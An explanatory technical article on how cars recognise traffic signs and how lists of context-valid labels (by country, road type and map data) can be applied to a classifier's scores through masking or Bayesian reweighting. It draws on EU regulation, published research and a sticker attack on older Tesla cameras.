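# Limiting a classifier to the labels that are valid in context: the case of traffic signs

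## How a car reads a traffic sign and how the reading goes wrong

Traffic sign recognition is a driver-assistance function that finds road signs in the picture from a car's camera and shows the driver what they mean. The camera usually sits on the windscreen near the inside mirror, and the result appears on the instrument cluster, the central screen or a head-up display (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*). Some cars also pass the speed limit to the cruise control. Since 2024 the European Union has required every new car to have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which determines the speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that the safety organisation Thatcham Research found one model displaying the wrong limit one time in four.

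A car identifies signs with a classifier, a program that takes an image and picks one label, such as "speed limit 50" or "stop", from a fixed list. The classifier works from the image of the sign, but the car usually has other information as well, such as the country, the type of road, the limit stored in the map and the time of day. This information is the context, *c*. Rules can turn the context into a valid list, *V(c)*, of the labels that make sense in that situation, and software can then exclude every other label or lower its score. The list would leave out an 85 mph limit on a city street, but it would also leave out a genuine new sign that the rules' authors had not heard of. The value of the constraint therefore depends on how many errors it prevents compared with how many correct readings of new or changed signs it suppresses.

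### From video to a single label

Most commercial systems are closed, but in *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) describe a complete system, Edge-TSR, in enough detail to follow step by step. They built it for Indian roads at night and run it on a $399 Nvidia computer, which they chose to approximate the cost and power budget of a stand-alone sign-recognition camera.

A neural network called the detector first scans the frame and draws a box around anything that looks like a sign, without identifying the sign. The software drops boxes less than 15 pixels wide or high because they hold too little detail to read. A tracker then gives each remaining box an identity number that persists from frame to frame, so that all views of one physical sign stay together. The software expands the box by 20% on every side, cuts out that area and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. A second network,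 the classifier, takes this crop and scores each of 41 labels. To save computing time, detection and classification run only on every third frame, and the system carries boxes and labels forward in between.

A single crop can be blurred or half hidden, so the last step combines the labels from several crops. For each tracked sign, the system keeps the five most recent labels and the classifier's confidence in each. If the most frequent label appears at least three times with an average confidence above 0.6, the system locks it. The system then keeps reporting that label until another one appears at least three times in the window with an average confidence more than 0.05 higher.

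On video of dense city traffic, this procedure raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%. Neither half of it achieved much alone. Voting without locking reached 65.17%, and locking without voting reached 62.64%, which is worse than using no memory at all, because the system committed itself to the first confident prediction even when that was a passing mistake. (Accuracy here means the share of all visible signs that received both a correct box and the correct label. A sign that the detector missed therefore counts as an error, and no rule about labels can repair that kind of error.)

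These figures look poor next to the ones researchers usually publish, and much of the difference comes from how the systems are tested. When Mishra and colleagues ran three earlier systems on still images and then on the raw video the stills came from, accuracy was 17 to 21 percentage points lower on the video. The still-image collection left out frames with severe glare or blur, which a moving car does encounter.

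Voting across frames removes temporary errors, such as those from a burst of headlight glare, but not errors caused by something on the sign itself. If every clear view of the sign produces the same wrong label, the vote selects that label. The errors that remain after voting are therefore disproportionately persistent ones. Looking at the same sign again won't fix them, but information from outside the image might.

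### Why the classifier always names something on its list

The classifier's raw scores, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ for a list of *K* labels, can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Every exponential is positive, and the denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The system reports the label with the largest probability and treats that probability as its confidence.

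Suppose a toy classifier has only three labels, "speed limit 35", "speed limit 45" and "stop", and gives them raw scores of 2, 0 and −1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. A different image that matches all three labels much less well, with scores of −8, −10 and −11, gets the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The probabilities therefore don't show that the second image matched every label poorly. A softmax probability is best understood as how likely a label is if the correct label is on the list, with no share left for "none of these".

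Classifiers of this type all share this problem. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025), which studies it in plankton images, notes that a traditional softmax layer assigns every input to a known class. It describes an alternative, Bendale and Boult's OpenMax, which computes an extra score for "unknown". No method of this sort comes with a general guarantee because, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains, no finite training procedure can ensure that a system detects all unfamiliar inputs without some assumption about what they look like.

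Adding an "unknown" label, as Edge-TSR does, gives the classifier another option, but there is no strong reason to expect that label to cover a sharp view of something new. Edge-TSR's 41 labels, which also include "tampered" and "advertisement", come from a collection of Indian night-time images that Mishra and Lone (2025) assembled in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*. The classifier learns "unknown" from examples, like any other label, and those examples are signs too blurred, hidden, small or cut off for a person to classify.

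Mishra and colleagues recorded a separate video of signs that were either outside the 41 labels or familiar in meaning but unusual in form, and the classifier's accuracy on it was 37.05%. The classifier correctly labelled one unfamiliar directional board "unknown" with 91% confidence, but it also labelled a decorative blue roadside board "direction" with 89% confidence. That is far above the 0.6 needed for locking, so the voting step would have preserved the error.

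### Where the list comes from

A classifier's labels are usually the classes in its training data. The best-known collection of traffic sign images is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues compiled from about ten hours of daytime driving in Germany and described in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). Their recordings contained 70 classes of sign. They discarded short sequences, then classes with fewer than nine remaining sequences, which left 51,840 images in 43 classes. A network with only those 43 outputs cannot correctly label a sign from the other 27 classes, which were also on German roads at the time.

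Later collections are broader. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) presents artificial images of 211 German sign classes, including some that Germany introduced in 2020. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes TS-1M, which merges published datasets and internet sources from around the world. It has 454 classes and 1,267,558 images, including altered copies added for variety.

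The best entry in the original GTSRB competition, a committee of neural networks, labelled 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.84% for the average person looking at the same crops. TS-1M is harder. The strongest model in the main comparison by Zhao and colleagues was CLIP, which learned from paired images and text and reached 95.33%. The widely used ResNet-50 reached 92.60%, but its accuracy fell to 87.68% on crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, the size of a distant sign in the image.

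For a constraint, which wrong label the classifier chooses matters at least as much. Stallkamp and colleagues found that most of the methods they compared, and people too, tended to confuse speed limits with other speed limits and triangular danger signs with other danger signs, getting the overall shape right but the number or symbol wrong. This somewhat limits how much a valid list can help, since any road with speed limits will have several of them on its list.

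The effect of limiting labels by country also depends on how many countries the label list covers. Every label in GTSRB is German, so limiting the classifier to German signs removes nothing. A classifier with a worldwide list, like that of TS-1M, can mistake a German sign for one used only in another country, and the same rule would remove those foreign labels.

### Misread signs, altered signs and signs for another road

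A car's dashboard may show the wrong speed limit because the classifier misread an ordinary sign, because somebody altered the sign, or because the system correctly read a sign that governs a different road. The chance that a list of valid labels will help is quite different in each case.

Washington's *Kia EV9 Owner Says 'It Was Time to Get Up to 90'* reports a misreading that involved no tampering. On the owner's morning commute, the adaptive cruise control read road signs marked "9H" and "9D" as 90 mph limits. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* warns that the system may mistake numbers or pictures on other signs for a speed limit. Probably no commuter road has 90 mph among its valid limits, so even a crude rule should have caught this error.

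The best-known altered sign comes from an 18-month project at the security company McAfee, described in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The researchers began in the laboratory with a webcam and their own classifier, and designed stickers that made it label a 35 mph sign as 45 mph. They then tested signs with stickers on two Teslas, a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, and the car's display showed 85. They removed stickers one by one and found that a single piece of black electrical tape about two inches long, which extended the middle bar of the 3, was enough to cause the misreading.

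The misreading affected the car's speed as well as its display. When the driver double-tapped the lever to switch on the cruise control, the car took 85 mph as its target and began to accelerate. Some press coverage overstated the acceleration. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but according to McAfee, the testers braked well before the car reached its target.

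The result concerns one generation of Tesla's equipment, "hardware pack 1", which used a Mobileye camera system built around the EyeQ3 chip. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016 (Fortune, 2020), but many of the cars were still on the road. McAfee told both companies about the problem in the autumn of 2019, and neither announced plans to change the existing equipment. Mobileye said that its more recent versions dealt with the problem. McAfee's researchers could not reproduce the error in a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, in what they called very limited testing. The newest Teslas did not appear to read speed limit signs at all. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small, persistent change to a sign can make a commercial system misread it and affect the cruise control, but weak evidence about any car on sale today.

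According to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*, Mobileye replied that a human could have misread the sign too. A driver might mistake the 3 for an 8, but would most likely still doubt an 85 mph limit on a road that looked like a 35 mph road. A list of valid labels is meant to reproduce this doubt.

McAfee's two results, 85 in the car and 45 in the laboratory, also show which errors such a list can and cannot catch. On a city street whose valid list runs from 15 to 45 mph, reading a 35 mph sign as 85 is an *implausible error*, meaning that the wrong label lies outside *V(c)* and the constraint can catch it. Reading the same sign as 45 is a *plausible error*, because the wrong label is inside *V(c)* and the constraint allows it. The size of the mistake doesn't determine its type. On a country road where both 30 and 80 km/h are legal limits, reading 30 as 80 is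 a plausible error, however dangerous it is. The cause, such as tape or motion blur, doesn't determine the type either, but it matters a great deal for security because an attacker can choose which wrong label to aim for.

Signs for another road fit this scheme badly, because the label is correct. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* warns that the car may display a limit from a sign at an exit or at a junction with a side road, and that it may go wrong when a supplementary plate restricts the limit to certain weather, times or types of vehicle. Kia also lists signs on nearby roads and signs attached to other vehicles. In all these cases the classifier may have read the sign correctly, and the mistake is applying the result to this car in this lane. A list of valid labels helps only when the other road's limit happens to be impossible on this one. It might reject a 15 mph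 sign from a car park beside a motorway, but it would accept a 45 mph sign on a parallel road if 45 is also a legal limit where the car is. Catching that error takes information about where the sign stands and which lane it faces.

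## Building the list of labels that are valid in each context

In Thatcham Research's tests on real roads, new cars sometimes displayed speed limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. None of these is a legal limit on UK roads, according to FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, wants manufacturers to filter out readings that fall outside the recognised limits of each market. This filter would be about the simplest possible list of valid labels. It depends only on the country, and a developer could write it as one short row of numbers per country.

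Some private car parks have 5 or 10 mph signs, so the cars may have read a few real signs correctly. The filter should drop such a reading once the car is back on the road, but with this list it would also drop the reading in the car park, where it is correct.

To build a useful list, developers choose the context variables, find an authoritative source for the rules, encode the rules in a form that software can evaluate, and make someone responsible for keeping them current. In practice, they choose the variables and the source together, because distinguishing motorways from other roads is useful only if some rule treats them differently.

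### What the EU's catalogue of signs contains

For speed limits in Europe, the obvious authority is Annex II of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical requirements for ISA. The annex lists speed limit signs in one table per member state, and officials use it when they test a car for approval. Each row gives a sign, sometimes a note, and the limit the car should show for each of six vehicle classes: passenger cars (M1), two classes of bus (M2 and M3), vans (N1) and two classes of lorry (N2 and N3).

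The numbers that appear on ordinary speed limit signs, leaving aside zone signs, differ a good deal between countries:

| Country | Speed limit signs in the catalogue (km/h) | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5, 10, then every ten from 20 to 130 | 14 |
| Belgium | every ten from 30 to 120 | 10 |
| Ireland | 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 100, 120 | 7 |
| Greece | 40, 50, 60, 90, 110, 130 | 6 |

A rule that allows only the labels valid in a country catches more errors in some countries than in others. If a classifier reads an Irish 50 sign as 90, the rule catches the error because Ireland's list has no 90. It would miss the same error in Germany, where 90 is a valid label.

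The Greek row shows the danger of copying the catalogue without checking it. A list made from it would exclude every 30, 70 and 80 km/h sign in Greece, and it is hard to believe that there are none. Each of these signs would cause a *wrongful exclusion*, meaning that the sign's true label is missing from the valid list. The European Commission wrote the catalogue for approving cars, "without prejudice to the applicable national traffic rules", so a sign's absence from it is weak evidence that the sign does not exist.

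Germany's table also has a rule about road type. The rows for 110, 120 and 130 each carry the note "this sign only available on motorway". In the notation of valid lists, this gives

$$V(\text{Germany, motorway}) = \{5, 10, 20, \ldots, 130\}$$

$$V(\text{Germany, other road}) = \{5, 10, 20, \ldots, 100\}$$

The rule removes three of the 14 numbers on ordinary roads and none on motorways, where roadworks can bring very low limits. In a village, it marks a 30 sign misread as 130 as implausible, but it doesn't catch a 30 misread as 80, because the catalogue does not tie 80 to any type of road. A developer should also check the note against German traffic law before using it as a hard constraint, which gives every label outside the valid list a probability of zero. Some German dual carriageways look much like motorways but are not legally motorways, and a 120 sign on one of them would break the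 rule.

The Greek notes on road type are harder to encode. According to the note on the 50 sign in the European Commission's consolidated text of September 2023, this value reflects the maximum city speed limit. It is unclear from the table whether this means that no city street has a limit above 50, or only that 50 is the general limit, which a sign on a particular urban road could raise.

### The sign on the road and the limit for the vehicle

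Several Belgian entries depend on the region and the vehicle. F1, the sign for the start of a built-up area, means 50 km/h by default, but a car may treat it as 30 if it can determine its region. F3, the sign for the end of a built-up area, means 90 for a passenger car, or 70 if the car can determine its region. An ordinary 90 sign means 90 for a passenger car everywhere, but it can mean 70 or 75 for a bus away from the motorway and 60 or 70 for a lorry over 7.5 tonnes, depending on the region and the type of road.

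A classifier should identify the sign beside the road, so it should give the F1 sign the same label in every region. Other software should then work out the limit. The two jobs are easy to mix up when the rules come from a table that combines them. In Germany, for example, a heavy lorry has a limit of 80 on the motorway even when it passes a 120 sign. If a developer removed every limit above 80 from the lorry's list of valid labels, the classifier could no longer label the 120 sign correctly and might report 20 instead.

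A list of valid labels does not help a car work out how long a speed limit lasts, because that problem arises even when the car has read the sign correctly. In Czechia a posted limit ends at the next junction, whereas in Germany and Austria it doesn't, according to Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě?* ("How does sign reading in a car work?"). The car could use maps to detect that it has passed a junction, but manufacturers do not ask suppliers for this function, so Czech drivers get warnings about limits that have already ended.

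### How the car learns its context

The car needs to know where it is to use the right list. It can work out the country from its satellite position, but the EU regulation also allows the manufacturer to have the driver choose the country from a menu. The car must then keep that choice after a restart, so if the driver crosses a border and forgets to change it, the car will keep using the previous country's list. With the lists above, a car still set to Belgium would exclude every 130 sign in Germany, along with the 5, 10 and 20 signs. The regulation is even less strict about regions within a country, where the manufacturer may use whichever limit is more common across the regions.

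The car finds the *road type* by matching its position to a map. An Auto.cz article quoting Hana Stolařová, who leads the development of sign reading at the car-parts supplier Valeo, explains that positioning lets a car detect that it is on a motorway even when the sign on the slip road is covered or missing. The European Commission notes that a map with only the coordinates of urban areas, main expressways and motorways could be enough.

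Satellite positions can be several metres out, so the system may place a car on the wrong road where a service road runs right beside a motorway. If it places a car on the motorway when the car is really on the service road, the list of valid labels is too long and the car loses some protection against misreadings. The opposite mistake makes the list too short, and a car in Germany would then reject genuine 110, 120 and 130 signs. Slip roads, roads stacked above each other and roads newer than the map create the same problem.

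A cautious developer can deal with this by letting the car keep a set *R* of road types that fit its position, and accepting any label that is valid on at least one of them:

$$V = \bigcup_{r \in R} V(\text{country}, r)$$

Near the motorway, *R* contains both road types, so the 130 sign stays on the list. Several kilometres from any motorway, *R* contains only ordinary roads, so the rule applies in full. The same approach works near a border, with a set of countries instead of road types. It catches fewer errors where the context is uncertain.

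The *map limit*, the speed limit stored for the current stretch of road, is a poor basis for excluding labels, even though it looks like the most informative variable. If the valid list held only the map's limit, the camera could never report that the limit had changed. Detecting such changes is a large part of the reason for having a camera, and the EU regulation gives posted numerical signs precedence over the car's other information. Map limits are also often wrong. Auto.cz reports that most cars do not update their maps online, so the data becomes outdated. Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla Model Y in Thatcham's tests performed poorly in the countryside because its map data was worse there. Across all roads, the car displayed the correct limit at 82.6% of the points where the limit changed.

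Map data may also not be an independent check on the classifier. *How Does Google Maps Know The Speed Limit* (Frank, 2026) explains that Google Maps uses AI to combine Street View imagery with the user's GPS location when it gives the local limit. A limit on a map may therefore be a machine's earlier reading of the same sign. If tape or dirt misled both machines, their agreement would add very little evidence that the reading was correct.

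*Time* and *vehicle class* mostly affect what a sign means, so they matter less for the list. A plate that restricts a 30 limit to school hours is still there at midnight. The car has a clock but can't use it to tell whether today is a school holiday. The manufacturer knows the vehicle's class but not whether the owner is towing a trailer today. The regulation does not require the car to take account of trailers, weather, time of day, time of year, the driver's age or experience, standing bus passengers, dangerous goods or oversized loads. Where the car can't take account of one of these, it defaults to the most common condition. For the valid list, though, it is safer to include the signs for every condition the car can't sense.

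### Rules from texts, from people and from counts

Legal texts include signs that drivers rarely meet, which is a large advantage over the alternatives, but reading them takes work. The United States has more than 800 federally approved signs, and ten states have conventions of their own. The EU catalogue covers only speed limits, and a sign classifier also needs rules for everything else, including overtaking. A Belgian road-safety group found that Tesla's driver-supervised self-driving system often exceeded speed limits and tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

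Those American figures come from *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (Kim, Henson and colleagues, 2020). The researchers work at the car-parts supplier Bosch, where staff must label road signs in images from test drives around the world. To help them, the team built a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "this sign has an octagonal plate" or "this sign belongs to the US convention". Software can query these facts in any combination, so a developer can request just one country's signs. Bosch's tool uses the GPS position stored with each image to pick the country's part of the graph.

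Kim and colleagues paid online workers to build most of the list. For each country or state, at least three workers had to agree on an official source. Other workers then looked at pictures of the signs from these sources and recorded shape, colour, icons and text, and an expert at Bosch reviewed their answers. Each batch included one sign with known answers, which exposed workers who cheated. The workers were right 98% of the time on most questions about shapes, icons and text, but 35% of their answers about variants and units were wrong. For example, some gave the unit of a speed limit as "miles", and some missed the hours on a no-parking sign. These details determine when and how a sign applies, so they need the most careful review.

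The graph cut the number of candidate signs from 845 to an average of 8.92, a reduction of 98.9%. This is not a good guide to what a list of valid labels would achieve, because all 845 signs were American and so were already limited to one country. The reduction came from describing the sign itself with three to five features, such as a yellow background or a diamond shape. The researchers took these features from the official pictures rather than from blurry photographs. The 98.9% is also a reduction in candidates, not in classification errors.

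In a smaller but more relevant experiment in the same paper, Kim and colleagues trained a network on German signs and had it identify ten types of yellow, diamond-shaped American sign by comparing photographs with official pictures. Its first choice was correct 60% of the time with 30 pictures to choose from and 73% of the time with ten. Shortening the list helped, but the true sign was apparently always on it, so the experiment doesn't measure the errors that occur when a shorter list leaves out the true sign.

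Counting the signs in recorded drives is cheaper than reading laws or paying workers. It also captures local habits that aren't written into any law, such as how rarely a town has a 5 km/h limit. But it can miss rare signs. If a sign makes up a share *p* of all signs, the chance of not seeing it among *n* independently sampled signs is $(1-p)^n$, which is still 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Bosch's test recordings from American cities contained 6,253 sightings of signs, so a sign that never appeared in them could still account for about one sighting in 2,100. Splitting the data by country and road type makes this problem worse because each context has fewer sightings.

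Some datasets also leave out rare signs by design. Anyone who counted labels in the German benchmark would conclude that the 27 classes its makers discarded never occur. Label counts are a reasonable basis for a soft constraint, which lowers the weight of an unlikely label, but a bad basis for a hard constraint, which excludes the label.

### Having a language model write the rules

Large language models offer a way to save some of the work of encoding. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, tested how well they can turn a written description into logic. Earlier research on "constraint acquisition" usually learned rules from examples of valid and invalid combinations, and invalid examples are hard to collect for road signs. Here the model gets only a text and a list of variables with their meanings. For the German motorway note, the variables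 might be *DE* (the car is in Germany), *M* (it is on a motorway) and one variable for each label, and the correct output would be

$$(DE \land \neg M) \Rightarrow (\neg L_{110} \land \neg L_{120} \land \neg L_{130})$$

The model writes its answer as a logical formula or as Python code. If the answer contains a syntax error, the model receives the error message and tries again. Other software converts the result to a standard form and builds it into the last layer of a neural network, so the network gives every forbidden combination a probability of zero.

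To score a formula, the researchers compared the set of combinations it allows, $\hat{V}$, with the set that an expert's formula allows, $V$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|V \cap \hat{V}|}{|\hat{V}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|V \cap \hat{V}|}{|V|}$$

Precision is low when the rules allow too many invalid combinations, and recall is low when they exclude valid ones. Bortolotti and colleagues stress that wrongful exclusions matter most, because the network can never predict a combination that the formula forbids. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

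On a new benchmark of 18 tasks, the best of 11 models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reached an average F1 of 0.786, with a precision of 0.796 and a recall of 0.838. More detailed descriptions raised the average F1 across all the models from 0.330 to 0.455. The format also affected the results, and the models did best when they wrote code for CPMpy, a Python library.

These averages include poor formats and prompts. With a detailed description and the best format, gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of the formulas were exactly equivalent to the expert's. All the models tested were open-weight, with at most 117 billion parameters, so the strongest current models can probably do better.

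One of the two inexact formulas, for the driving-scene task road-r, forbade some valid combinations and allowed some invalid ones. The network's F1 on that task was 0.22 with this formula and 0.31 with the expert's rules. The formula's errors may not be the reason, though, since F1 also fell by 0.09 on a task where the generated rules were exactly right. The clearest example of harm is from a logic task where a small model, qwen3-8b, wrote a formula that kept only 2% of the valid combinations, and the network's F1 dropped from 0.81 to 0.70.

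Rules that were too permissive did little harm in these experiments. The researchers suggest that this is because the network trained with the rules in place and could learn to avoid the invalid combinations the rules allowed. A manufacturer that adds a list of valid labels to an already trained classifier would not get this benefit.

For traffic signs, translation is probably the easier part of the problem. Even a perfect translation of the Greek table would exclude the 70 and 80 signs. The output is small enough for people to check. With 14 numbers, three road types and 27 member states, there are 1,134 combinations, and a reviewer who knows the local roads could check one country's 42 in a few minutes. Having a language model draft the rules and a person check the resulting lists seems better than relying on either alone.

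### A separate classifier for each region

A coarser method, which needs no rules, is to use a separate classifier for each region. NVIDIA supplies its SignNet classifier in separate versions for the United States, the European Union and Japan. The American models have 273 distinct labels, the European ones 232 and the Japanese one 151. In NVIDIA's sample program, the user selects the model with a command-line setting, which defaults to an American model.

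This has the same effect as a hard constraint based on region. The European model cannot report a sign that exists only in America, because it has no output for one. But a single model for the whole EU cannot use the fact that Ireland has no 90 signs or that Germany puts 130 signs only on motorways. NVIDIA adds that the European models may also suit other countries that follow the Vienna Convention, the treaty behind most European sign designs, which would enlarge the effective region further.

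Choosing the wrong region is also harder to notice with regional models. An American model on a German road will still produce American labels, some of them with high confidence. A single classifier with a worldwide list would still score the German labels, so software could detect that signs outside the valid list scored higher, which would suggest that the context might be wrong. A developer can combine the methods by applying finer rules to a regional model's labels.

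### Who keeps the rules current

In Europe, the manufacturer is the natural choice to maintain the list, because the regulation already makes it responsible for related data. It must keep the car's speed limit detection reliable for at least 14 years after the car leaves the factory. It must also offer map updates at least once a year, and may charge a reasonable fee for them only after the first seven years. The version of the data must be easy to check. A sensible manufacturer would treat the lists of valid labels the same way, and record the source, date and area of every rule. Some rules also need an end date. For example, the Czech table includes motorway signs that are valid only until 31 December 2025.

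To keep the list current, the owner should rely more on reports from the road than on changes to the catalogue. The consolidated text of 2023 lists a single amendment, and a decision of the EEA Joint Committee (2024) shows that it only corrected certain language versions. In Bosch's system, annotators who cannot find a matching sign choose the closest one and flag the gap, and the team uses these flags to add missing signs to the graph. A car could similarly report places where its camera repeatedly captures a clear sign that the list excludes.

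Official tests put little pressure on manufacturers to update the list quickly. If a country introduced a sign, or changed the speed limit that a sign without a number implies, in the 12 months before an approval test, the testers leave that sign out of the score unless the manufacturer asks them to count it.

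## Applying the list to the classifier's scores

For an image *x*, the classifier gives each label *y* a probability, *p*(*y*|*x*). Software can apply a valid list to these probabilities as a hard or soft constraint. Engineers usually call the hard constraint masking. The soft constraint multiplies each label's probability by a weight that reflects how likely the label is in the current context.

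Both methods need the full set of probabilities. If a supplier's camera outputs only its final label, the car can check that label against the list and reject it, but has no second choice to replace it with.

### Setting the excluded labels to zero

To apply a mask, the software keeps *p*(*y*|*x*) for every label in *V(c)* and sets the rest to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again, a step known as renormalisation. That sum is the *valid mass*, the total probability that the classifier gave to labels on the list before masking:

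$$m(x,c) = \sum_{y \in V(c)} p(y|x)$$

$$p_{\text{masked}}(y|x,c) = \begin{cases} p(y|x)\,/\,m(x,c) & \text{if } y \in V(c) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Programmers often get the same result by setting the excluded raw scores to minus infinity before the softmax.

Here are two invented views of a 35 mph sign on a city street, where the valid list runs from 15 to 45 mph:

| Label | First view, before | First view, after | Second view, before | Second view, after |
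|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Others outside the list | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Valid mass | 0.42 | | 0.35 | |

Without the mask, the car would report 85 both times. The mask corrects the first error, because 35 scored highest among the valid labels. Masking guarantees only that the label is valid, however, and in the second view the highest-scoring valid label was 45, which is still wrong. A car that takes 45 as its limit in a 35 zone is less dangerous than one that takes 85, but the driver is also less likely to notice the error, because 45 is a plausible limit.

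Renormalising also hides the conflict between the image and the context. In the second view, the classifier gave 45 a probability of only 0.25, but masking raises this to 0.71, as if the camera had seen a fairly clear 45 sign. That is above Edge-TSR's threshold for locking a label, so three such views would lock the wrong limit. Masking can produce a high probability however little the classifier gave to the valid labels. If the classifier gives 35 a probability of 0.0008 and 25 a probability of 0.0002, with the rest on labels outside the list, masking still gives 35 with 80% confidence. Software should therefore store the valid mass along with the label, since a low value can serve as an alarm. But the valid mass can't show which correction to trust, because it is nearly the same in the two views (0.42 and 0.35).

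*Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) proves that masking never turns a right answer into a wrong one if the rules are true. This holds for traffic signs because masking divides the probabilities of all the valid labels by the same number, which doesn't change their order. If the true label is on the list and had the highest probability before masking, it still has the highest probability afterwards.

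A mask therefore loses a correct reading only when the list wrongly excludes the true label. It corrects an error only when the classifier's first choice is not on the list and the true label scores highest among the labels on it. So constraint coverage, the share of errors that the rules would exclude, is an upper limit on the share that masking can correct. Both views above count towards coverage, but the mask corrects only one of them.

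If the classifier has an "unknown" label, every valid list should include it. Otherwise the mask would redistribute the classifier's probability for "unknown" among the speed limits.

### Weighting labels by how common they are

A mask treats a label as either possible or impossible. The soft version starts from *P*(*y*|*c*), the share of signs in context *c* that have label *y*, and combines it with the image through Bayes' rule:

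$$P(y|x,c) = \frac{p(x|y,c)\,P(y|c)}{p(x|c)} \propto p(x|y)\,P(y|c)$$

The likelihood, *p*(*x*|*y*), measures how well the image fits the label. The denominator is the same for every label, so the software can leave it out and renormalise at the end.

The last step replaces *p*(*x*|*y*,*c*) with *p*(*x*|*y*). This assumes that, for a given label, the context doesn't affect the camera image, which is only roughly true. For example, an 80 on a motorway is more likely to be an illuminated sign on a gantry than an 80 outside a village is. Small differences like this probably do little harm, but the assumption fails badly when the same cause produces errors in both the camera image and the map.

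There is also a problem with the classifier's output. A softmax classifier doesn't produce *p*(*x*|*y*). It produces a probability for each label given the image, and this already includes how common each label was in the training data. Multiplying it by *P*(*y*|*c*) would count label frequencies twice. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction, which is to divide by the training frequency first. If the subscript *t* marks quantities from training, then

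$$P(y|x,c) = \frac{p_t(y|x)\,\dfrac{P(y|c)}{p_t(y)}}{\sum_{j} p_t(j|x)\,\dfrac{P(j|c)}{p_t(j)}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a speed limit of 50 a probability of 0.60 and a limit of 80 a probability of 0.40. Suppose also that signs for 50 were three times as common as signs for 80 in its training data, but the two are equally common on the current type of road. Without the correction, the equal weights change nothing and the car reports 50. The correction divides the score for 50 by three relative to the score for 80, so the car reports 80 with 67% confidence.

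Masking is a special case of this formula. If *P*(*y*|*c*) is zero outside the list and proportional to the training frequencies inside it, the ratios cancel and only the mask is left. Using a mask therefore means assuming that the valid labels occur in the same proportions as in the training data.

Davis (2020), in *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors*, tested the correction in a simulation where the shares of two equally common classes changed to 80% and 20%. Among 10,000 new samples, the correction reduced the error rate from 15.9% to 11.2%. Errors on the common class fell from 1,269 to 362, but errors on the rare class rose from 319 to 756 out of 2,000. The method is meant to minimise total errors, and it did, but it misclassified more than a third of the rare class. For traffic signs, the rare class might be a temporary speed limit at roadworks. An overall error rate would hide this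 loss, so a developer who weights labels by frequency should check the rare signs separately.

### How much evidence can outweigh the context

The advantage of a soft constraint is that the software can still report a label outside the list when the image is very clear. Suppose the software multiplies the probability of every label outside the list by one-twentieth. In the first view above, 35 still ranks first, with 82%. But if the classifier gives 85 a probability of 0.99 and 35 a probability of 0.01, then 85 ranks first with 83%, whereas a mask would remove 85 and give 35 a probability of 100%. The most probable label outside the list ranks first whenever its original probability is more than 20 times that of the most probable valid label.

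A soft constraint needs more careful preparation than a mask because it only works well if the classifier's probabilities are realistic. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) note in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*. A common remedy is to divide all the raw scores by a number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax. If *T* is 2, the ratio of 99 to 1 between the two labels shrinks to about 10 to 1, which is too small to overcome the weight of one-twentieth, so the car reports 35. With a mask, the temperature changes the confidence but not the choice of label, because dividing all the scores by the same number keeps them in the same order.

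It is not obvious how best to prepare the classifier's scores for reweighting. In experiments on ordinary photographs, Sipka and colleagues used a separate adjustment for each label as well as the temperature. This raised accuracy after reweighting from 69.1% to 70.6% when the training data was balanced, but often made the result worse when some labels were much more common than others, as they usually are in traffic sign collections. In their experiments, estimating the training frequencies from the classifier's average output on the training images generally worked better than counting labels. On Places365, a collection of pictures of different kinds of places, accuracy was 33.0% with the average output and 28.0% with label counts.

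### A camera and a map on German roads

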